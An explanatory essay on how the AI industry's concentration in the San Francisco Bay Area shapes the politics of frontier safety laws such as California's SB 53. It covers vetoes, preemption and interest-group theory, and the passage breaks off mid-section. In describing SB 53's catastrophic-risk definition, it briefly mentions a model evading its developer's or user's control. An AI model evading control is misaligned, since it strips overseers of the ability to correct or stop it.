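# The Geographic Concentration of the AI Industry and the Politics of Frontier Safety Law

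## Where frontier AI is developed and how a safety law is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training one costs so much that only a few companies do it, and most of the American ones have their headquarters in or near the San Francisco Bay Area. A frontier safety law is a binding law meant to prevent large-scale harm from these models. Its costs fall on a few firms in one place, while it protects people almost everywhere. Legislatures in California and New York have passed bills of this kind since 2024. Governors have vetoed or softened some of them, and the White House and members of Congress have tried to stop states from writing their own AI rules. How much the industry's location explains these events depends on where frontier AI is developed and how safety laws are made.

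### What a safety law can require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a model built on broad data for general use) trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If 10,000 chips each performed 10^15 operations a second, they would need about 116 days of continuous work to reach that threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer", but the heavier duties fall only on "large" ones, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

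Computing power is an imperfect stand-in for capability, because a model trained with less of it can still turn out to be dangerous. The legislature acknowledged this in its findings and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year. But with this measure, a company can work out before training begins whether the law covers it.

SB 53 targets "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

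Most of the act's requirements concern disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. It may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. Because each company writes its own framework, the state mostly enforces commitments that companies set for themselves. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

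SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to outside evaluators but not to hire any, whereas an audit law would go further and require an independent body to check the company's work. Rules that can delay or stop a product are stricter still. The Hill describes SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, as an attempt to require safety testing before release and to hold developers accountable for potential harm. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Companies are likely to fight a shutdown rule harder than a disclosure rule, because disclosure takes some staff time and causes some embarrassment, while a shutdown can take away the product.

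### Where the industry is

The AI industry looks very concentrated or hardly concentrated at all, depending on whether one counts headquarters, staff, money, data centers or users.

The best-known figure, which counts headquarters, comes from the Office of the Governor of California. In *ICYMI* (2025), published in March, the office announced that the state was home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies worldwide, and Newsom repeated the number when he signed SB 53. The office did not say who made the count. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, traced the number to a Forbes list, but placed the 32 companies "in or close to Silicon Valley" rather than just in California. Forbes publishes its AI 50 list in April, so the March announcement presumably used the 2024 edition.

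The Forbes list is narrower than the phrase "top AI companies" suggests. For the latest edition, Forbes (2026) considered only privately held companies, which rules out Google and Meta. It took nominations, added candidates with the help of the venture capital firms Sequoia and Meritech, and screened them with an algorithm that a Sequoia partner wrote. Judges, many of them investors, reviewed the top 70, sitting out decisions on companies they had a stake in. Forbes's editors then chose the final 50, which they did not rank. Many of the listed companies, such as the music generator Suno, train no frontier models. So "32 of 50" is a count of promising startups chosen by venture investors and editors. The count has barely changed. In September 2025 the governor's office gave 33 of the top 50 "privately held" companies in *Californication of AI?* (2025), then went back to 32 of 50 eleven days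 later in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025). Aixploria's *Forbes AI 50 2026* (2026), a weaker source, counts 33 on the current list.

OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, Google is in Mountain View and Meta is in Menlo Park, all in California. The main American frontier developers outside the state are SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's xAI in early 2026 and is based in Texas, and Microsoft and Amazon, which are based in Washington state. The most important developers outside the United States are in China. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up the estimated training compute of notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

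Staff are harder to locate, and job advertisements are the usual substitute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found 170,881 California postings in 2025 that asked for AI skills. That was 17.2 percent of the American total, against 8.1 percent for Texas and 6.6 percent for New York, though California's share has fallen from over 25 percent in 2012. These figures cover any job that asks for AI skills, so a hospital analyst post counts the same as a research post at OpenAI. The people who can build frontier models are a much smaller group. PitchBook-NVCA's quarterly *Venture Monitor* (2026) describes them as scarce and clustered on the West Coast, particularly in the Bay Area, but gives no number. *Building AI cities*, by Muro, Jacobs and Liu (2023), credited the San Francisco and San Jose metropolitan areas with about a quarter of American AI conference papers, patents and companies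 in 2021. The governor's office claims a quarter of "all" AI patents and papers for California, which looks like the same figure with the word "American" dropped.

The Bay Area's lead is largest in investment, though published estimates of its share also vary most there. *The AI Weekly* (2026), published by the Japanese bank MUFG, cites a Boston Consulting Group finding that the region receives over 70 percent of North American AI venture funding. *Artificial Intelligence and California's Future* (Fan, 2026), a brief for the business association Silicon Valley Leadership Group, puts the region's 2025 total at $122 billion, more than three-quarters of American AI investment. The governor's office reports 51 percent, but only of the money raised by startups on Carta, a platform that keeps startups' share records. The venture capital trade association NVCA (2026) puts California's share of venture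 capital in all sectors at about 60 percent.

A few very large deals account for much of the Bay Area's lead in funding. According to PitchBook-NVCA's regional figures, Bay Area companies raised $98.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which was 69 percent of the national total of about $144 billion, in 21 percent of the deals. Anthropic's $65 billion round made up two-thirds of the Bay Area's sum. Without it, the region's share would have been about 43 percent.

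Data centers, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run models, are mostly elsewhere. The largest that Epoch AI, a research group, has identified is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which draws 1,246 megawatts. The next four are in Indiana, Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Among the large AI sites Epoch AI tracks, Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa four each. California ranks higher when data centers of every kind are counted. Pew Research Center's *Virginia, Texas and Georgia lead the country in planned data centers* lists 277 operating there in February 2026, behind Virginia's 398 and Texas's 296. But only 54 more were planned or under construction in California, compared with 170 in Texas and 287 in Virginia. A legislator in Ohio is thus more likely to encounter the AI industry through large data centers and their electricity use than through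 research jobs.

Users are the most scattered of all. Microsoft estimates, in figures reproduced by Stanford HAI, that 28.3 percent of Americans used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 64 percent of people in the United Arab Emirates, 60.9 percent in Singapore and 44 percent in France. The United States ranked 24th in the world. The benefits of a safety law spread even more widely than AI use, since people who don't use AI can still be victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack.

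### Measuring concentration

Economists often express geographic concentration, the degree to which an industry's firms, workers or sites lie in a few places, with the location quotient. It is the industry's share of local jobs divided by its share of national jobs:

location quotient = (industry jobs in the state ÷ all jobs in the state) ÷ (industry jobs in the country ÷ all jobs in the country)

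A quotient of 1 means that a state has exactly its proportional share. Stanford HAI's data allow a rough estimate using job postings instead of jobs. In 2025, 4.26 percent of California's postings asked for AI skills, against 2.56 percent nationwide, which gives a quotient of about 1.7. California had about 10 percent of all American postings and 17 percent of the AI ones. The quotient is 1.6 in Washington state, 1.25 in New York and 0.93 in Texas, which ranks second in the raw count. Washington, D.C., has the highest quotient, 2.4, based on fewer than 14,000 postings, so a high quotient can describe a small place with a narrow job market.

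For frontier developers alone, the quotient would be far higher. Suppose, with invented figures, that they employ 10,000 people in a country with 160 million jobs, and that 8,000 of those people work in a state with 18 million jobs. The industry's share of local jobs is 0.044 percent and its share of national jobs is 0.00625 percent, so the quotient is 7.1. Only one worker in 2,250 in that state works for a frontier developer. An industry can therefore be extremely concentrated in a state and still employ almost none of its voters. Its political influence there then has to come mainly from something other than votes, such as tax revenue, investment, donations or prestige.

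### Which companies a state law reaches

A state can generally regulate any company that does business there, wherever the company is based. SB 53 covers any "person" that has trained a frontier model, regardless of headquarters, so a developer in Austin or Shenzhen that passes the thresholds and offers its model to Californians has the same duties as one in San Francisco. The Constitution's guarantee of due process sets the outer limit. Since *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), the Supreme Court has allowed a state's courts to hear claims against an out-of-state company when the claims arise from its deliberate dealings in that state.

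If OpenAI moved to Texas but kept selling ChatGPT in California, it would still have to publish its framework and model reports. To avoid the law, it would have to leave the California market, which would cost far more than moving an office. A move might still loosen some duties. The whistleblower rules are in California's Labor Code, which mostly protects people who work in the state, and the rules on models that a company uses only internally would probably have a weaker legal basis if all that use happened elsewhere.

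An exit threat is a firm's warning that it will move, invest elsewhere or withdraw its product if a law passes. A company that relocates takes payroll and tax revenue with it but remains subject to the law. A company that withdraws its product escapes most of the law but gives up its customers. The threat to relocate works only on the home state, where the industry's main firms are based. Any company can threaten to withdraw its product from any state, but this threat is credible mainly where the market is small.

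### From committee to signature

A state bill usually has to pass at least one committee and a floor vote in each of two chambers. For example, Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced California's SB 53 in January 2025. After the Senate passed it, the bill went to Assembly committees. A committee analysis by the California Assembly listed Anthropic in support, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed, and three other business groups opposed unless the bill was amended. Most bargaining over text happens in committee, and a bill that dies there gets no floor vote in that chamber. The California Legislature's floor analysis shows that the Assembly amended SB 53 on September 5, days before the session ended, so the Senate had to agree to the changes. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a legislative tracking page, records that it did so on September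 13 by 29 votes to 8. Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

At that last stage, a governor can act as an executive brake. The term covers any governor, president or national government that vetoes, weakens or delays a safety bill that a majority of legislators support. The brake's strength depends on the vote needed to override a veto, which varies considerably by state.

| State | Share of each chamber needed to override | Senate votes | House or Assembly votes |
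|---|---|---|---|
| California | Two-thirds | 27 of 40 | 54 of 80 |
| New York | Two-thirds | 42 of 63 | 100 of 150 |
| Illinois | Three-fifths | 36 of 59 | 71 of 118 |
| Kentucky | Simple majority | 20 of 38 | 51 of 100 |
| West Virginia | Simple majority | 18 of 34 | 51 of 100 |

In Kentucky or West Virginia, the coalition that passed a bill can usually pass it again over the governor's veto if the session has not ended. A veto there does little more than delay the bill and start a public argument. California's threshold for an override is high, but the 29 senators who voted for SB 53 were two more than it requires. Still, the California legislature has not overridden a governor since about 1980. Legislators of the governor's own party seldom want to fight the governor, who decides on many bills after the session ends.

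A governor can also use the threat of a veto to change a bill's text. New York governors routinely do this through chapter amendments, which are changes that the legislature agrees to make in exchange for the governor's signature. The legislature finishes most of its work in June, but its leaders can send bills to the governor as late as December. The governor's staff negotiate with the sponsors, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature passes a second bill with the agreed changes in the new year. Even without a veto, the law that companies must follow can therefore differ substantially from the bill that legislators passed in June, so counting vetoes understates a governor's influence.

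Once a law is in force, the attorney general also matters. Voters in 43 states, including all five in the table, elect the attorney general separately from the governor. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty. A governor cannot order the attorney general to drop a case, and an attorney general can also sue companies under existing consumer protection statutes. This independence is partial because the governor still proposes the budget that pays for the lawyers, and incident reports go first to the Office of Emergency Services, which answers to the governor.

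### Federal limits

A state law that survives all this can still be preempted, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause lets federal law displace state law on the same matter. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, or courts can infer preemption when a state duty conflicts with a federal one or when Congress has taken over a whole field. Preemption does not have to mean a weaker rule. Congress can set a minimum and let states go further, or set a single national standard that no state may exceed. It can also bar state rules while putting little in their place, which is the version advocates of safety laws fear most.

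In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but as Fan points out, only Congress or the courts can overturn one. By mid-2026, PitchBook-NVCA reported, Congress had a bipartisan bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have combined federal guardrails with a temporary ban on state AI laws.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. It also voids any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, cannot adopt its own frontier safety ordinance.

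Even where Congress has not acted, the Constitution limits how states can regulate interstate commerce. Courts infer this limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, from the Constitution's grant of power over interstate commerce to Congress. They almost always strike down state laws that favor local businesses over outsiders, but they usually uphold a law that treats both alike unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits", the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). SB 53 applies the same thresholds to every developer, so a challenger would have to argue that its burden is excessive or that California is in effect regulating the whole country.

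The Supreme Court made that second argument much harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so most of the cost fell on farmers who couldn't vote there. The Court upheld the law and declined to adopt a general rule against state laws with large effects elsewhere, though the justices disagreed about how judges should weigh a law's moral benefits against its economic costs. A frontier safety law in California would put much of its cost on California companies. The same law in New York or Illinois would be more like the pork law, because most of the cost would fall on companies in another state.

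## What theories of interest-group politics predict

A frontier safety law has concentrated costs and diffuse benefits, meaning it costs a few parties a lot each and benefits very many people a little each. Economists and political scientists have studied what happens to such laws since the 1960s. The best-known theory is that the few usually beat the many because they have more reason to fight. But legislatures do pass such laws, and the theory doesn't account for where the few live, which matters in a country that elects its legislators by district.

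### Why small groups organize

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson attacked the assumption that people with a common interest will act on it. When a lobbying campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who paid nothing, so each member does best to let the others pay. A member will pay for the whole campaign alone only if

member's share of the group's gain > cost of the campaign ÷ the group's total gain

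Suppose a safety law would cost five developers $100 million each and, by making a disaster less likely, would be worth $50 to each of a state's 40 million residents. Suppose also that either side can shift the law's chance of passing by 50 percentage points if it spends $20 million on lobbying. Each developer's expected gain from fighting the law is $50 million, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign if it had to. The residents' combined expected gain from supporting the law is $1 billion, four times the developers', but each resident's is only $25, so none of them has a financial reason to pay for a campaign.

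Olson thought that large groups overcome free riding mainly by offering benefits that only members receive, such as insurance or a professional journal. Michael Giberson (2010), writing on the blog Knowledge Problem, points out that Olson was mostly interested in how groups organize, although people often cite him for the broader claim that concentrated interests win. Olson's theory explains why developers have lobbyists, but it does not show that the lobbyists get what they want.

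People also join and fund causes much more often than Olson's theory predicts. His defenders reply that members get private benefits such as companionship and moral satisfaction, but this makes the theory hard to disprove, since one can find a private benefit behind almost any donation. A better explanation is that a large group can organize without most of its members paying. The political scientist Jack Walker found in the early 1980s that many American citizens' groups had started with money from foundations, wealthy individuals or government. A few rich donors who worry about AI can likewise finance a campaign on behalf of 40 million people who may never hear of it.

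### Regulation as a bargain

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry obtains regulation for itself, and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A political party needs votes and resources, and an industry can supply both. Voters have little reason to study a rule that costs them a few dollars a year. A representative who refuses favors to ten large industries will face ten determined opponents at the next election, and will not gain enough support to offset them from the many people who benefited slightly from each refusal.

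Stigler wrote that industries ask governments for cash subsidies, barriers to new competitors, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it competed with the railroads by serving two or more stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

For AI, this suggests looking for developers that want a safety law because it would burden their rivals more. An expensive audit rule might have that effect, since a company with billions in revenue could absorb the cost more easily than a startup. SB 53 doesn't fit the idea well, because its heavier duties don't apply to smaller companies. Stigler had noticed, though, that small firms tend to do better in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their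 daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in "The Theory of Economic Regulation", although scholars now identify the article with that idea (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*). Posner's *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) called the economists' version of capture the most promising theory available but found significant weaknesses in its logic and evidence. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), published in ProMarket by the University of Chicago center named after Stigler, argues that regulation is sometimes, but not always, worse than the problem it addresses.

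Stigler's theory is hardest to reconcile with laws that passed despite opposition from well-organized industries, such as the American car safety legislation of the 1960s. Some economists answer that these laws also help established firms, by raising competitors' costs or keeping newcomers out. That is sometimes true, but assuming that every law has a hidden winner makes the theory untestable.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, made Stigler's argument less one-sided in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, the regulator sets a price to maximize political support. A higher price wins support from the industry and loses it among consumers, so the regulator raises the price only until the next increase would lose as much support as it gained. The price usually ends up between what the industry wants and what consumers want.

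The same reasoning works for the strictness of a safety law. Let *s* run from 0, for no law, to 100, for the strictest bill on offer, and suppose an official's political support is

M(s) = 20√s − 2s

where the first term is support from voters, who care most about the first protections, and the second is opposition from developers. Support peaks at s = 25, so the official signs a weak law rather than none. If a disaster doubles voters' interest, the first term becomes 40√s and the peak moves to s = 100. The numbers are invented, but they show how an official who never changes principles can gut a bill one year and sign it in full the next.

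This approach is weak because it assumes officials seek only political support and have no convictions of their own. Peltzman (1981), in *Current Developments in the Economics of Regulation*, wrote that research in the field threatened to outgrow theoretical boundaries that had only recently seemed adequate.

### Wilson's four types of politics

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, thought that who wins a fight over a policy depends on how the policy distributes its costs and benefits. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of the book Wilson edited on the subject, gives Wilson's names for the four possible combinations. Some of the examples below are Wilson's.

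| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics: unions and employers fight over labor rules | Entrepreneurial politics: car safety rules, frontier safety laws |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics: a subsidy for one product | Majoritarian politics: social security |

Stigler's theory describes client politics well, but a frontier safety law belongs in the same category as car safety law, where the beneficiaries are too scattered to organize and someone has to act for them. Wilson called that person a policy entrepreneur. The entrepreneur may be a legislator, an activist or a journalist, and gains publicity, office or the satisfaction of winning. Ralph Nader, whose 1965 book attacked American carmakers over safety, is the standard example.

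*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson 1980) describes how Wilson expected such campaigns to go. Legislators have much to win and little to lose by drawing attention to the issue. They present it as a fight against an evil, preferably one tied to a named company, and avoid compromise because it would weaken the moral appeal. The claim about compromise needs qualification in states where a governor can veto the bill. After the veto of SB 1047, which included a shutdown rule, its sponsor, Senator Wiener, introduced SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure.

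Wilson also distinguished adopting a new policy from amending an old one. He thought new policies usually need a change in public opinion that organized groups can't produce alone. That change may come from "dramatic or critical events", exceptional leadership or ideas that spread through the media. Once the policy exists, people soon take it for granted and argue about its details.

Gustavsson objects that Wilson never settled what to measure costs against. In his Swedish example, a top income tax rate of 60 percent takes from the few and gives to the many if the baseline is no income tax, but it benefits the few if the existing rate is 65 percent. For AI, the choice of baseline changes the kind of politics one should expect. Passing a safety law where none exists is entrepreneurial politics. Weakening a law already in force gives a few companies a large benefit at a small cost to everyone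 else, which is client politics and favors the industry. Wilson would answer that the public comes to regard the law as legitimate, but few voters have an opinion about incident-reporting deadlines.

DeLong reports another objection, from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, that often nobody knows who will bear the costs or receive the benefits. AI is an extreme case, since the main benefit of a safety law is a disaster that does not happen. One reply is that politics follows what people believe about costs, whether or not they are right, but then both sides will try to change those beliefs. Developers will argue that the costs are diffuse, because everyone would wait longer for new medicines, and safety advocates will try to make the possible victims easier to picture.

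Wilson did not expect his scheme to explain everything. He wrote that a single-cause theory is "about as helpful as a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease". He gave an independent role to ideas, including those officials had learned in college. DeLong adds that theories of regulation change regulation once people believe them, as he thinks capture theory did in the 1960s and 1970s.

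### Investment and exit

None of this explains why a governor would worry about companies that employ few voters and have not lobbied. *Politics and Markets* (1977), by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, offers a reason. In a market economy, private companies decide where to invest and whom to hire, but voters blame elected officials when jobs disappear. Officials therefore try to keep business confident without being asked. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. He later compared the market to a prison for policy, because a reform that alarms investors is punished with lost jobs.

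The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who dislike how an organization treats them can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could plausibly leave. A developer can combine voice with the threat of exit by lobbying against a bill while hinting at a move to Texas. Residents have only voice on this issue, since moving to Nevada would not protect them from an AI-assisted cyberattack.

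Critics usually object that Lindblom treated business's power over officials as a constant, which can't explain change. American business lost a long series of political fights between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, as the political scientist David Vogel showed in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), though officials depended on private investment throughout. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson answered in 2002 that the power business gets from this dependence varies with how easily companies can move. It is stronger against a single state, which companies can leave for another, than against the federal government. If they are right, a governor should fear an exit threat more than a president does, and should fear it most from an industry that can move cheaply.

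AI developers are hard to place on that scale. They own few local factories, and most of their data centers are already elsewhere. But they depend on a small pool of skilled people concentrated in the Bay Area, and a company that left could lose many of them. Companies have reason to exaggerate their willingness to leave, and a governor can't easily tell whether a threat is real. A more realistic risk may be that existing headquarters stay while new offices and startups go elsewhere.

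### When one state's rule spreads

Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that large markets with strict rules can lead other places to tighten theirs, whereas fear of exit suggests that states will compete to be lenient. His main example was car emissions. According to Henry Josephson's summary in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Congress let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country in 1970, tightened the national limits to California's level in 1990, and allowed other states to choose between the two. In 1994 twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's newer rules.

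Vogel called the spread of strict standards the California effect. The term now usually refers to companies following a large jurisdiction's strict rule everywhere, even without new laws elsewhere, because that is cheaper than keeping two standards. The law professor Anu Bradford, who studied this effect in the European Union, argued that it requires five conditions. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the political will to make them strict. The thing it regulates must be hard to move out of its reach, and making a separate version for each market must be expensive.

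Josephson, then a student fellow at the University of Chicago, applied these conditions to three kinds of AI rules that California might adopt.

| Kind of rule | Chance of a California effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for models trained on Californians' personal data | About 80% | Developers can't sort Californians' data out of a huge training set, and training twice is expensive |
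| Safety duties above a threshold of training compute | About 20% | Little public demand in 2022, and a developer could sell an earlier, less-trained version in California |
| Rules that depend on how risky a use is, as in the EU's AI Act | About 80% | The EU's rules would probably spread too, and the two would reinforce each other |

Josephson's 20 percent now looks too low for a law like SB 53, which he wrote too early to consider. California has since shown the political will that he found missing. The cheaper version for Californians would also not free a developer from the law's main duties, because SB 53 covers any company that has trained a model above the threshold. A safety framework published for California is public everywhere, and a company can't sensibly assess the risks of the same model differently for Oregon. His doubts remain strong about rules that change how the product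 behaves. A developer can add a warning or a filter for users in one state at little cost, just as a company can add a line to a website telling customers that they are talking to a bot.

Josephson also explains why it matters what triggers a law. Companies could easily escape a rule for models built in California by training them at data centers in Nevada, but a rule for models sold to Californians would be harder to escape. States compete to be lenient when a rule applies to where a company is, and they have much more power when it applies to where the company sells. This distinction settles much of the argument between those who expect a race to the bottom and those who expect standards to rise.

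### What clustering changes

Geographic concentration makes an industry easier to organize. Executives in the same city can meet easily and share lawyers, and each will notice if another does not contribute. Stigler expected this effect when he studied how occupations such as barbers and dentists obtained licensing laws. When he pooled 11 occupations, he found that states licensed an occupation earlier if a larger share of its members worked in large cities. The occupation's size made no clear difference. He acknowledged that the results for individual occupations were not robust.

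An industry in one place has few legislators who depend on it. By contrast, car dealers are each small, but almost every legislator has some in the district. Stigler saw an important exception for a small industry with "geographical concentration in a sparsely settled political subdivision". With 8,000 employees, frontier developers would be a tiny share of California's workforce. In a state with 280,000 jobs, roughly the size of Wyoming's workforce, they would employ one worker in 35, and that state would have as many U.S. senators as California. AI developers have settled in California, which has the most people per senator and is therefore the worst state for gaining influence this way.

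A company can donate to legislators outside its own district, which can partly make up for the industry's presence in only a few districts. Concentration can also hurt the industry, because the researchers who understand the technology best live near the companies, and some of them want it regulated. Based on jobs alone, one would have expected Wiener, a San Francisco senator, to oppose SB 53.

### A worked example

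Suppose the state from the earlier example, with its five developers and 40 million residents, has a single chamber of 100 seats, and the developers' staff live in eight districts. The law would bring $2 billion in benefits and cost developers $500 million. If legislators look only at jobs in their own districts, 92 of them have no reason to vote against the bill. It passes easily, provided that a policy entrepreneur gets it to a vote.

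The governor also considers the tax revenue that developers and their employees bring in, and sees a 5 percent chance that the law will drive away $10 billion of it. The expected loss is $500 million, which brings the law's total cost to $1 billion, still half its benefit. A governor who counted every dollar equally would sign the law.

Governors probably do not weigh every dollar equally. Each resident's $50 benefit comes as a slightly lower chance of a disaster, which most will never notice, while a $10 billion budget shortfall would be obvious. Let *w* be the weight the governor gives to a dollar of residents' benefit, relative to a dollar of lost revenue or company costs. The governor signs if *w* × $2 billion exceeds the total cost.

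| Chance of losing $10 billion | Expected revenue loss | Total cost | Governor signs if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0.5 billion | 0.25 |
| 5% | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion | 0.50 |
| 10% | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion | 0.75 |
| 15% | $1.5 billion | $2.0 billion | 1.00 |

Each extra percentage point of exit risk raises the threshold by 0.05, so companies gain a lot by persuading the governor that a 5 percent risk is 10 percent. But the true risk may be close to zero under a law like SB 53, because a company cannot escape it by moving its office.

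The arithmetic does not fully explain why legislators and governors would disagree. An expected revenue loss of $500 million is $5 million per district, against a benefit of $20 million per district, so legislators face the same four-to-one ratio of benefit to cost as the governor. The difference has to come from blame, because voters judge a governor by the state's economy and rarely hold any one of 100 legislators responsible for it. Legislators may also vote for a bill because they expect a veto, which lets them take credit without risking the consequences. In that case the 92 votes overstate the bill's support, and many of those legislators would not vote to override the veto.

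### Five predictions

1. Chambers in the home state will pass safety bills. Most members represent districts without developers, and a sponsor can win attention by taking on famous companies. Stigler's theory points the other way, since donations can reach every district and a committee can kill a bill quietly. The prediction fails if bills regularly die before a floor vote or if members from districts without developers vote no as often as the rest.

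2. Executives in the home state will act as brakes. They answer for jobs and revenue across the whole state, and a company can bargain with one governor more easily than with 51 legislators. Peltzman's reasoning suggests that they will weaken bills more often than they kill them. A veto alone would be poor evidence for this prediction, because governors also veto bills that they think are badly written. Better evidence would be a governor who cites the risk of losing the industry, or who signs the same rules once that risk has fallen.

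3. States without developers will go further. Consider a state of 10 million people where developers have no staff. The law is worth $500 million to its residents, the companies' costs fall elsewhere, and the governor has no payroll to lose. But such a state has less leverage over the product. If complying costs each developer $100 million, a company will withdraw unless it earns at least $10 per resident there, compared with $2.50 in the state of 40 million. The state's residents may also already be protected by the home state's law, through the California effect, which leaves a local sponsor less to offer. And some governors hope to attract AI companies or already host their data centers, so having no developers does not mean having nothing to lose.

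4. An industry that loses in the states will seek preemption. One federal law can replace fights in 50 capitals, and since the companies have already organized, another campaign costs them little extra. Weakening laws already in force is also client politics, which favors them. But California has only 52 of the 435 seats in the House and two of the 100 in the Senate, so developers need allies from other states. They also face organized opponents, because preemption takes power away from state legislators and attorneys general. The theories therefore predict that the industry will try, without predicting that it will succeed.

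5. A shock, a split in the industry or compensation will unlock a stalled law. A disaster makes diffuse benefits vivid and raises *w*, as Wilson's account suggests. A split happens when some developers already do what the law requires and would like their rivals to bear the same cost, which gives the sponsor allies with money. Compensation works because the law is worth more than it costs: in the example, a payment of $12.50 from each resident would cover the developers' entire $500 million. Voters may refuse to pay companies to be careful, so compensation would more likely take the form of subsidized computing power or protection from lawsuits. This is the easiest prediction to confirm by accident, since after almost any law passes one can find a scandal, a friendly company or a concession. It carries weight only when the same bill failed beforehand and little else changed in between.

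## What statistical studies show about votes, rules and relocation

The five predictions rest on theory and on numbers invented for illustration. Economists and political scientists have tested the same ideas on older industries, where there are enough votes, states or factories to run a regression. This method estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding other measured factors constant. None of these studies is about AI, and most are about laws that differ from a frontier safety law in who pays and who benefits.

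### Clustered industries and trade protection

Trade barriers suit this kind of research because governments grant them industry by industry. Early studies disagreed about whether geographic concentration helps an industry obtain them. In *Industrial Location and Protection* (1999), the political scientists Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt distinguished between how close together an industry's workers live and how few congressional districts they live in. An industry in one large metropolitan area is easy to organize, but its workers may vote in a dozen districts, while an industry of the same size in one rural valley has a single representative. Busch and Reinhardt compared both kinds of concentration in American industries with nontariff barriers such as import quotas. Industries whose workers lived close together were more likely to have protection, while those concentrated in few districts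 were less likely to have it.

Causation could also run the other way, since a quota can keep factories open in towns that would otherwise have lost them. Import quotas are client politics in Wilson's sense, so the result bears more on preemption than on the safety laws that developers resist. AI developers are close to one another but located in few districts. Data centers outside California may give them influence in more districts, although a finished data center employs few people.

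Proximity may also make workers more active in politics. Busch and Reinhardt (2000), in *Geography, international trade, and political mobilization in US industries*, found in survey data that workers in trade-exposed industries took more part in politics if their industry was geographically concentrated. Factory towns also tend to have unions and long-standing neighbors, so concentration may not be the cause. The argument also assumes that the workers want the same thing, which is plausible for steelworkers and import quotas, but AI researchers disagree about safety laws.

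Which districts matter depends on how a country's parties work. Fiona McGillivray, a political scientist, compared Canadian and American tariffs in a 1997 article and extended the argument to other countries in *Privileging Industry* (2004). Where parties control their members' votes, as in Canada, leaders favor industries concentrated in marginal districts, because those seats decide who governs. Where members vote more independently, as they did in Congress at the time, large industries spread over many districts do better. With so few countries to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of party discipline from other differences between them. Neither pattern would help frontier developers in California. Their staff live mostly in and around San Francisco, where Democrats win by wide margins, and the area elects only a small part of either chamber.

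### Whether legislators vote with local industry

A representative from a coal district who votes against a climate bill may be serving local employers, or may be a conservative who would have voted no anyway. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2009), in *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis*, found an unusually good way to tell these apart. They studied House votes on two laws from 2008: a foreclosure relief act, which offered up to $300 billion in federal insurance for renegotiated mortgages, and the $700 billion bank rescue. They modeled each vote as

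chance of a yes vote = constant + *a* × ideology + *b* × constituents' interest + *c* × industry donations

Ideology here is a score that political scientists calculate from all of a member's past votes. If members voted on ideology alone, *b* and *c* would be zero.

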